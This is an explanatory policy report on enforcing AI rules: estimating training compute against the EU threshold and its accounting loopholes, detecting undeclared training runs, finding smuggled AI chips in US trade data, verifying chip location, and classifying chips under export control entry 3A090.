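The first method starts from the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and working out how to adjust them takes about four more operations each. With *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

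C ≈ 6 × P × D

For models that use only part of their network for each token, *P* includes only the active parameters. This simple formula works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report that it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they ran, *H* is their peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is the share of that speed they achieved on average. *U* is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

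For a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (15 trillion), the first formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. This training would take 26 days on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, if the chips averaged 40% of that speed. If they actually averaged 45% over the same 26 days, the second formula gives 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

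Now suppose the developer spent another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP having an AI model write some of the training data. If the rules count this compute, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the extra duties apply. If they don't, the developer does not have to notify the Commission.

The European Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold.

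### Seven principles for deciding what counts

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed rules that would be hard to game but wouldn't discourage safety work:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer expends on developing the model, including work that did not lead directly to the final version.
2. Exclude existing resources that other people have made openly available.
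3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures are impractical to obtain.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

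The first principle is the most controversial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only the training that produced the final model and leaving out abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of a project into exempt activities. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum because they think failed experiments contribute more to general knowledge than to any one model.

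The second principle could also create a loophole. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again, and call it an open resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count the compute used to train anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

The two papers also disagree about safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer could justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues would not, because it is often hard to tell whether a technique makes a model safer or more capable, and many do both.

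The sixth principle addresses the trade-off between machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute to produce, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes none. A developer facing only one threshold could switch to whichever kind of data kept it below that threshold.

### How the Commission treats the doubtful cases

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The table compares how the Commission treats five doubtful cases with what the seven principles imply.

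| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless others made the data freely available | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Count, unless the teacher is someone else's open model | Exclude |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, unless it only reduces risks | Not named; the general rule suggests counting most of it |
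| Abandoned runs | Count | Exclude if only people learned from them |
| Modifying another developer's model | Count the new work, but exempt an open base model | New duties only if the modification takes over a third of the original compute |

**Synthetic data.** The rule on discarded samples determines whether the earlier example crosses the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10¹¹ parameters could write 7.5 trillion tokens with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer trained on only a tenth of those tokens and the Commission counted only that tenth, the total would be 9.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. But the Commission also counts the rejected samples, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones, and this brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold.

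The developer might still avoid the threshold by publishing the data, since compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data need not count. The Commission exempts this compute because such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet. Publishing would give competitors the data for free, which makes this loophole less attractive.

In **distillation**, a smaller or cheaper "student" model learns from a stronger teacher's answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training the teacher. The Commission also excludes the teacher's training from the student's compute, though it presumably counts the compute the teacher uses to write private training data for the student, since that data is synthetic. Excluding the teacher's training avoids counting it again for every student,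 but a very capable student may stay below the compute threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that a grader rewards. The updates to the model's parameters clearly count towards training compute. The attempts probably count too, since they are a kind of private synthetic data, but training a separate model as the grader does not. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, every token used for training takes 6P operations for the update and 20P for generation, so leaving out the attempts would reduce the count by more than three-quarters.

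The European Commission excludes from a model's training compute any exploratory research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This wording may become a problem as AI takes over more of the research. If an agent runs a hundred failed experiments and uses the results to design a better training method, the exception, read literally, would not cover that compute. Counting all of it could put many more models above the threshold, but ignoring it could leave out a growing part of what makes models better. Someone has to decide what the exception is for, and a better calculator would not settle that.

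**Modified models.** If another company fine-tunes the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would not normally take on a developer's duties, because it has used slightly less than a third of the original compute. But the resulting model has had 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and the original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work. Erben and colleagues would require notification in both cases, whenever the combined total is going to exceed the threshold.

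A compute rule may also be the wrong way to regulate modifications to a model. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For now, the European Commission expects few modifications to use as much as a third.

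### What AI could do, and what it would leave

Automating the arithmetic would save very little time, because developers can already do it quickly. Collecting the inputs takes longer, but large companies already have software for that. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many of them log the compute used by each project and that cloud providers give customers tools to track theirs. It also found no common standard for these records.

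AI could help more with sorting the records. A large developer may run thousands of jobs on its clusters, and somebody has to decide whether each one was training, data generation, a safety test or an abandoned experiment. A language model could read the code and job descriptions, label the clear cases and send the rest to an accountant or lawyer. Checking a sample of its labels would take much less time than labelling everything by hand, so the task is a good candidate for automation by the measures used for other tasks.

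Software can also look for inconsistencies. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two formulas with each other, then with the energy the chips consumed and the model's benchmark results. A model that performed unusually well for its reported compute would justify further questions. But these checks detect only large discrepancies. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold difference between the two formulas as evidence of non-compliance, while a twofold difference can arise innocently. The developer in the example, with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵, could stay below the threshold by understating that total by only about 5%.

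Rule-making has been faster than the sceptic would expect. The European Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July, less than three months later. In that time it also changed one of its proposed thresholds, after concluding that some of its example models were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research projects. AI could have shown how each draft rule would affect known models and how a developer might exploit it. The Commission would still have had to decide which models it wanted to cover. Its interpretation also isn't final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

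The guidelines are also not a formal standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested European standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates.

The Commission can legally demand documents from a developer, but it has to trust the developer to write them accurately. Erben and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the hardware formula, partly because its inputs reveal fewer secrets than the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. The formula also covers every training technique automatically, so it can't easily separate the techniques that count from those that don't.

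Cloud providers could supply more independent evidence, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers belong to the cloud company they use or are closely tied to it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for this data as proof of compliance. In nuclear material accounting, by comparison, inspectors can check an operator's figures against their own measurements. Chips that securely log their own activity could eventually allow a similar check, but the technology wasn't available when Erben and colleagues wrote.

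### Estimating compute from outside

Researchers outside the companies use the same two formulas with less information. Epoch AI keeps a database of estimates of models' training compute. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, the estimate takes one multiplication. If the developer publishes only the number of chips and the training time, the researcher has to assume a utilisation rate. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar results when all the inputs are known, and differ by at most a factor of two when researchers have to guess some of them.

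Moderate errors in the inputs can produce an error of that size. Suppose that an estimate depends on three independent guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Because the guesses multiply, their errors combine on a logarithmic scale:

exp(√3 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.0

If an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could be off by a factor of two in either direction, its plausible range would be 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. That may be precise enough to study long-term trends, but a regulator could not use it to settle a case near the threshold.

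If a developer discloses almost nothing, researchers can estimate training compute from benchmark results, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. To do this, they must assume how efficiently the developer used its compute. If the developer's methods were three times as efficient as assumed, the estimate would be about three times the true figure.

Epoch AI also studies data centres, using satellite images, building permits and information about their power supply. Large cooling units are often visible from above and suggest how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much electricity its chips can use. A site with 100 megawatts of power could run about 71,000 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averaged 40% of that, together they could perform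 about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

This is the most compute the site could have used to train one model in that time. The owner may have trained several models there, or used half the chips to serve customers. Someone who can see only the buildings cannot tell whether one model used 20% of the compute or all of it, so this figure could be five times too high for that model even if the power estimate is exact.

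AI can gather much of the information for both kinds of estimate. Language models can search company reports and permit applications, and image-recognition software can look for new buildings and cooling equipment. It is less clear how accurate an agent would be if it produced the whole estimate without a person checking the unusual cases.

There appears to be no published estimate of the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The main obstacle is that the companies keep the inputs to the formulas private. Applying the formulas already takes very little time, so AI agents would mostly produce more guesses from the same few clues. Labour is probably a bigger obstacle to tracking data centres, because there are many sites to watch and analysts can buy satellite images or read public permits without the owners' consent. AI could help them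 keep a much more complete map of large clusters, particularly if they also knew where chips go after sale.

### Recognising a training run

A map of clusters shows who could train a large model, but not whether anyone is doing so. To find out, a regulator would have to distinguish training from scientific computing and from inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with simple signs. If a customer rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections and keeps them busy for weeks, they are probably training a large model.

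A machine-learning classifier could use more detailed signals to distinguish training from inference. In conventional training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall together. The chips also pause at intervals to save the model's state. Inference usually involves smaller groups of chips, and their workload depends on how many people are using the model. The classifier would learn from labelled examples of both, using features such as average power, how regularly it fluctuates, and the volume of traffic between machines.

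Erben and colleagues consider such classifiers feasible and note that cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data, but they report no accuracy figures. Even a highly accurate classifier could raise mostly false alarms, because undeclared training runs are likely to be rare. If cloud companies ran 10,000 large workloads in a year and ten were undeclared training runs, a classifier that correctly labelled 99% of those runs and 99% of the other workloads would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 100 legitimate workloads. An inspector would have to investigate every alarm, and only about 9% would be real.

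Accuracy on ordinary records is also weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an operator with a reason to mislead it. Such an operator could divide the work among several cloud companies or change its usual pattern of use. Some disguises would make training slower or more expensive, which might discourage evasion even if it didn't prevent it. A separate team would have to try to deceive the classifier to find out how much protection this gives. AI agents could do much of that testing, since every attempt has a clear result, but they would need realistic data from large clusters, which few people outside the cloud companies have.

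Reinforcement learning makes the task harder even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In the earlier example, where a developer trains on one attempt in ten, generating the attempts accounts for 77% of the operations. Much of that training run may look like inference to a classifier that uses only power and network traffic data.

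## Finding smuggled AI chips in trade data

A regulator could find undeclared training runs more easily if it knew where the chips were. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces this rule. The agency's main problem is diversion, the movement of an export-controlled item to a buyer or country that is not allowed to receive it.

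Software can search far more trade records for signs of diversion than any team of analysts could read. But BIS already has more leads than its agents can follow up, and much of the information it needs isn't in those records.

### From licence to penalty

An exporter first works out which entry on the US control list covers its product, and then whether this buyer needs a licence. After that, a shipment can pass through six stages of enforcement:

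| Stage | What happens | Recent volume |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Officials review the exporter's application | About 30,500 applications |
| Shipment record | The exporter files data on the goods, the buyer and the destination | Over 32 million exports of dual-use items (2021) |
| Lead | An analyst, a bank or an informant points to a suspicious deal | Over 1,400 bank reports reviewed (by late 2024) |
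| End-use check | An officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in proper use | 1,840 checks in 73 countries |
| Investigation | Agents collect records, question people and stop cargo | 705 detentions and 232 seizures |
| Penalty | A court or BIS punishes the violator | 65 convictions and 53 administrative actions |

Undated figures are for 2025 and come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. The two older figures come from *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024). "Dual-use" items have both civilian and military uses, and AI chips are a small part of that category. The convictions include some for smuggling guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

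Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks took place before the goods shipped. The rest could show that goods had gone missing, but not prevent it. BIS officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 25 officers then, as there are now, each did about 65 checks that year, often in several countries.

In 2024 Axelrod, who then led export enforcement, had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, or one analyst for every 800,000 exports. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit now has 299 positions and $122 million a year. The unit has probably grown, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable because positions can be vacant or belong to support staff.

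BIS as a whole asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026 (BIS, 2025) and received $235 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*). For fiscal 2027 it has asked for $450 million, including enough to raise the enforcement unit to 669 positions. The House spending bill would grant the full amount (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*).

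### How software looks for diversion

One company can appear in different records under different spellings, in different alphabets or at a new address. Deciding which records belong together is called entity resolution. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military.

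Software can weigh each shared detail by how much more often it occurs when two records belong to the same company than when they don't. If two records of one company share a phone number 80% of the time, and records of unrelated companies do so once in 100,000 times, a shared number multiplies the odds of a match by 80,000. If the tractor maker could be any one of a million companies, the odds start at one to a million, so the shared number raises them to only 0.08, a probability of about 7%. If the two records also listed directors with similar names, and that multiplied the odds by another 100, the probability would be about 89%.

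This calculation treats the clues as independent, but they often aren't. A firm that registers companies for clients may give hundreds of them the same address and phone number. Sometimes the address itself is the best clue. BIS has placed 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on its Entity List, which covers foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, because those addresses housed hundreds of shell companies that diverted goods to Russia.

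A program can then join the matched records into a graph, where the points are companies, people, addresses and phone numbers, and the lines are links such as ownership. It can search the graph for short paths between a new customer and a listed company. A path might run through a shareholder register in China and shipping records in Azerbaijan, so an analyst with access to only one of these would miss it.

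Anomaly detection looks for deals that differ from normal trade. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes several recent chip cases with obvious anomalies. ALX Solutions, a Californian company, was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it went on to export. It allegedly named freight forwarders as the final users and took payments from companies that had received no goods. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, ordered advanced chips. Simple rules could flag all of these anomalies, but they would have looked less suspicious at the time than they do in hindsight, because many honest exporters are also new or use freight forwarders.

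Language models are most useful for documents that older software handled badly. A model can read a Chinese procurement notice or a Malaysian company filing, extract the buyers and directors, and add them to the graph. Some sellers also advertise controlled chips openly online, and a model could search for their listings every day. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 132 such listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100 chips, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

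It could also misread a name or invent a link. Each fact it extracts therefore needs a reference to the original document, which makes checking quick and gives prosecutors something they can use in court.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a program screens a million shipments, of which 100 are diverted. It detects 95% of the diversions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate shipments:

- diverted shipments flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
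- legitimate shipments flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are right. As with classifiers for training runs, most flags are wrong because violations are rare. For half of the flags to be right, the program's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

At its 2025 rate of 1,840 checks a year, BIS would need five and a half years to visit the recipients of all the flagged shipments. Reviewing the flags from a desk, at half an hour each, would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. A language model could do much of this review by looking up each buyer's history, premises and owners. If the review kept 95% of the real cases and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false flags would remain.

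A second review only works if it uses evidence the first one lacked, since two programs that rely on the same forged invoice will make the same mistake. Narrowing the search also helps. If the 100 diversions were among 10,000 high-risk shipments instead of a million, the first program alone would produce 95 true flags and 99 false ones.

In October 2024, BIS began automatically comparing every foreign party on a licence application with certain intelligence records, using the Commerce Screening System, built with the National Security Agency. Staff had previously done this by hand for about 800 applications a year. According to Axelrod, the system screened over 7,300 applications in its first two months and found over 420 that needed further review by a licensing officer. At that rate, officers would need to review about 2,300 of the 40,000 applications that BIS then received each year, nearly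 three times as many as staff could screen by hand.

Reports from banks had a higher yield than the invented program. BIS analysts could act on more than 160 of the 1,400 they reviewed, or about 11%. But bank staff had already flagged the reports as possible export violations, which gave the analysts a large head start. "Acting" on a report could mean just passing a lead to an agent, so the share that involved real violations may be much lower.

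For chip smuggling, nobody can measure the detection rate that the example sets at 95%, because nobody knows how many diversions go undetected. Extrapolating from known cases, CNAS estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A program trained on known cases has a similar weakness, because it learns to recognise smugglers who resemble those already caught.

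### What BIS buys

BIS now buys much of the data and software that CSIS called for, but on a small scale. IAPS's *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis* counts $14.9 million in contracts with nine suppliers between 2017 and 2026. The largest shares went to the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet ($7.1 million), the software company Palantir ($4.6 million) and Sayari ($1.7 million), which sells records of company ownership and trade.

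Palantir provides BIS with a data-analysis platform under a contract that runs until 29 October 2026. The contract tracker OrangeSlices AI puts the contract's total value at $9.1 million. This is higher than IAPS's figure, perhaps because it includes money BIS has not yet committed. In June 2026 BIS also gave Sayari a one-year contract worth up to $1.5 million for data on corporate governance. The Sayari contract is part of a pilot programme called the Commercial Data Hub, according to HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 1331L526C0002*.

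US Customs and Border Protection, a separate agency, is testing similar software from Altana. Axios' *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement* (2025) reports that the first phase would screen hundreds of millions of lines of transaction data.

None of this shows how well the tools find smugglers. The figures for Altana come from a press release. Sayari advertises data from over 200 jurisdictions, but its records may be incomplete in the places smugglers use. The descriptions of the Palantir and Sayari contracts don't mention language models, though the products may well include them.

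### More leads than agents

CSIS interviewed more than 50 people for its 2022 study and found that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main trade database was so unreliable that running the same search twice in a row could return different records. CSIS predicted that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive.

The study did not explain how it got those numbers, but one of its interviews allows a rough check. The interviewee said that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. If better software made the searching instant, the work would go 5 times faster (1/0.2, by Amdahl's law), which is the bottom of the predicted range. Anything above that requires faster analysis as well. Expecting that was optimistic in 2022 and is more plausible now that language models can draft an analysis,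 but it is still a prediction. One of the study's funders was Accrete AI, an AI company.

CSIS asked for $25 million a year for data, software and analysts. It asked for another $18.4 million and 48 positions for enforcement, because better analysis would uncover more suspected shell companies for agents to inspect or investigate. The analysts were already finding more candidates than the existing staff could inspect.

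Suppose that officers can make 1,800 checks a year and analysts give them 3,000 leads. If the analysts become five times as productive, they produce 15,000 leads, but officers can still make only 1,800 checks. The extra leads let officers choose better targets. If 5% of their checks used to reveal a diversion and 15% now do, they find 270 a year instead of 90. But once they are checking only the best leads, more analysis adds little, and finding more diversions takes more officers.

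Four years later, BIS describes much the same problem. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". He had a reason to stress this because he was asking for more money, but his budget request fits the claim, since it would fund about five new special agents for every new enforcement analyst (290 agents and 57 analysts, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

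David Peters, who now leads export enforcement, also wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. That suggests some violations take years to find and prove.

AI could shorten part of the work of enforcing export controls. To add a company to the Entity List, BIS needs evidence on its military ties, its technology and the likely effect of denying it licences. CSIS reports that preparing this evidence takes weeks or months, while the Russian or Chinese military can set up a new shell company in days. Most of the preparation is research and writing, which AI should automate about as fast as the literature searches that agents already do in alignment research. But to check whether 500 servers are still in a warehouse in Johor, an officer has to go there and count them, and few alignment researchers have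 to do anything similar.

Licensing suggests that better software alone may not help much. BIS took an average of 26 days to issue a licence in 2021. In 2025 it took 62 days to process an application, although it handled about a quarter fewer applications and had automated part of the screening. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* partly attributes the slower licensing to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS also chose to be stricter, which it considers an improvement.

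### How the recent cases came to light

The big prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 might show which methods find smugglers, but the public summaries of the two best-known cases don't describe how the smugglers were found.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which broke up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Straw buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with a made-up brand's, and the shipping papers listed the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". The law firm Morrison Foerster, which described the case, does not explain how investigators first found the network.

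The smuggling would have been hard to find from shipping papers alone, because they described ordinary goods. Payment records might have revealed more, since one defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, which made the servers. BIS helped lead the investigation and calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, but does not explain in its report how the case began. US trade data probably had limited value here because, according to CSIS, Commerce's own records cover direct exports from the United States but not re-exports of US goods from other countries. Colleagues at the company could have noticed strange orders, and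 emails or invoices could have confirmed them, but this is a guess.

The ALX case offers a firmer clue, because the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Morrison Foerster lists end-use checks, detained cargo and whistleblowers as typical starting points for enforcement cases. It doesn't list data analysis, but officers may have used it to decide whom to visit or which shipments to stop. Companies also report themselves. Axelrod said that disclosures of significant violations rose by nearly 70% after BIS announced it would punish companies more severely for deliberately not reporting them.

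We can't tell from these accounts how much data analysis contributes. BIS has good reason to keep its methods secret, since smugglers adapt to what they learn, and officials asked CSIS not to publish details of the data sources they use. But insiders in a smuggling scheme can clearly supply evidence that no trade database contains. CNAS recommends paying them for it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud. Those tips have helped bring in at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export controls.

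### Chips that prove where they are

Better data could help more than better analysis of existing data. CNAS suggests that BIS require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. Investigators could then compare what each seller reported with what the next owner reported, and ask about any chips that had disappeared in between. CNAS believes BIS could require these notifications under its existing powers.

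The chips could also help to show where they are. In one common design, a server in a known place sends a chip a message that only this chip can answer, using a secret key in its hardware, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds can be at most

100 × t km

from the server. Suppose that a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. It can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds, while a chip in the city could do so in a few. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up, so he can't make the chip seem closer than it is unless he extracts the key.

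Real networks add detours and delays. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that early versions locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not northern Vietnam from southern China, so the system would produce both false positives and false negatives near a border.

Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted therefore see location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. Suppose 100,000 chips abroad have to report their location, 500 of them have been smuggled into China and stopped reporting, and 2% of the others have stopped for innocent reasons such as a repair. About one in five of the chips that stopped reporting would be smuggled, compared with one flag in a hundred in the trade-data example. BIS would still have to send someone to look for the missing chips.

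Nvidia has written software that can identify the country a chip is in, but in February 2026 it appeared to work only on the company's newer Blackwell chips. Tang and Tran discuss location checks as a possible tool for regulators, not an existing requirement. BIS could make them a condition of export licences, as CNAS recommended in 2025. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills, including some on advanced chips.

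Location has also become a less reliable sign of a violation. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to buyers in China. Licensees have to document who will use the chips, including remote users, and prevent unauthorised resale. If an H200 is in China legally, its location doesn't show whether a permitted company or the army is using it. Tang and Tran expect such licence conditions to be very hard to enforce inside China, where US officials have little leverage.

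Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet, which leaves no shipment to trace. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would extend export controls to this kind of remote access. The Senate had not passed it when Tang and Tran wrote in February.

### When the rule is unclear

Even perfect trade data would not have settled whether American companies were allowed to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China, because that depended on export rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence for these sales, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that such sales require a licence. The guidance let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence.

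*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by FDD, a think tank that favours stricter controls, treats the guidance as an admission that the government had left a gap for a year. It describes the earlier sales both as illicit and as the result of a loophole, but a company that sells through a loophole has not broken the law. FDD concedes that nobody knows how many chips were involved.

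Ownership graphs could have identified many of these buyers, because a subsidiary often appears in a public register under its parent's name. A program could have listed every such sale within a day of the export filing. But whether to flag a sale depended on what the law required, which the Commerce Department left unclear for a year.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the restrictions on listed companies to firms connected to them by ownership. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, thought that analysts who kept finding hidden owners could make such a rule much more powerful. He also warned that such measures tend to stall because the Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. The government has since suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. While it is suspended, a listed company's ownership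 of a chip buyer may be a good reason for suspicion, but it is not necessarily a violation.

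## Classifying goods for export control with a language model

Whether an export needs a licence depends first on what the item is. The Commerce Control List describes the goods, software and technology whose export the United States restricts. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Commerce Department can require a licence for any of them. Commodity classification means finding the entry that describes a particular item. Exporters usually classify their own items, but if they are unsure they can ask the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. BIS then names the entry, down to the subparagraph if appropriate, or classifies the item as "EAR99" if no entry describes it.

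Current language models can probably do much of this work, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often they make mistakes on the items BIS needs help with.

### Working out an entry by hand

Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) of at least five characters. The entry for advanced chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for the category (electronics), the A for the product group (equipment and components), and the last three digits identify the type of item. A further letter, as in 3A090.a, marks a subparagraph.

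Entry 3A090 relies on two quantities. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

*M* is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. Chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × M is normally the speed on the datasheet. The second quantity, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (pieces of silicon), counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. These thresholds for data-centre chips come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

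| Subparagraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. This is more than three times the first threshold, so the chip falls under 3A090.a regardless of its area. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which also gives about 16,000 per chip.

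The arithmetic is easy, but someone could take the wrong speed from the datasheet. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high, which the chip reaches only on "sparse" data, where it can skip many zeros. The regulation requires the lower figure. Someone who used the higher one would get a TPP of 32,000. The ECCN would stay the same, but the chip would appear ineligible for the case-by-case review of sales to China that BIS has offered since January 2026, which is only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

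Once the exporter knows the ECCN, it must check whether the destination and the buyer make a licence necessary. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, sending an H200 to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence unless the recipient is American-owned. A German company could normally receive the same chip in Germany without a licence. But the exporter needs one if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

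Other chips are harder to classify. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 800 mm² of logic dies has a performance density of 5, which puts it under 3A090.b. If a quarter of that area uses older, planar transistors, only 600 mm² counts, the density rises to 6.7, and the chip moves to 3A090.a. If the maker designed and marketed it for gaming computers instead, neither subparagraph applies, because the TPP is below 4,800. The classification can therefore depend on a manufacturing detail that the datasheet omits, or on how the maker marketed the chip.

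For companies that manufacture or package other firms' chips, classification can also depend on who designed the chip. They must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a until they have specified evidence to the contrary, such as a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers with headquarters in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorised", so they need full approval.

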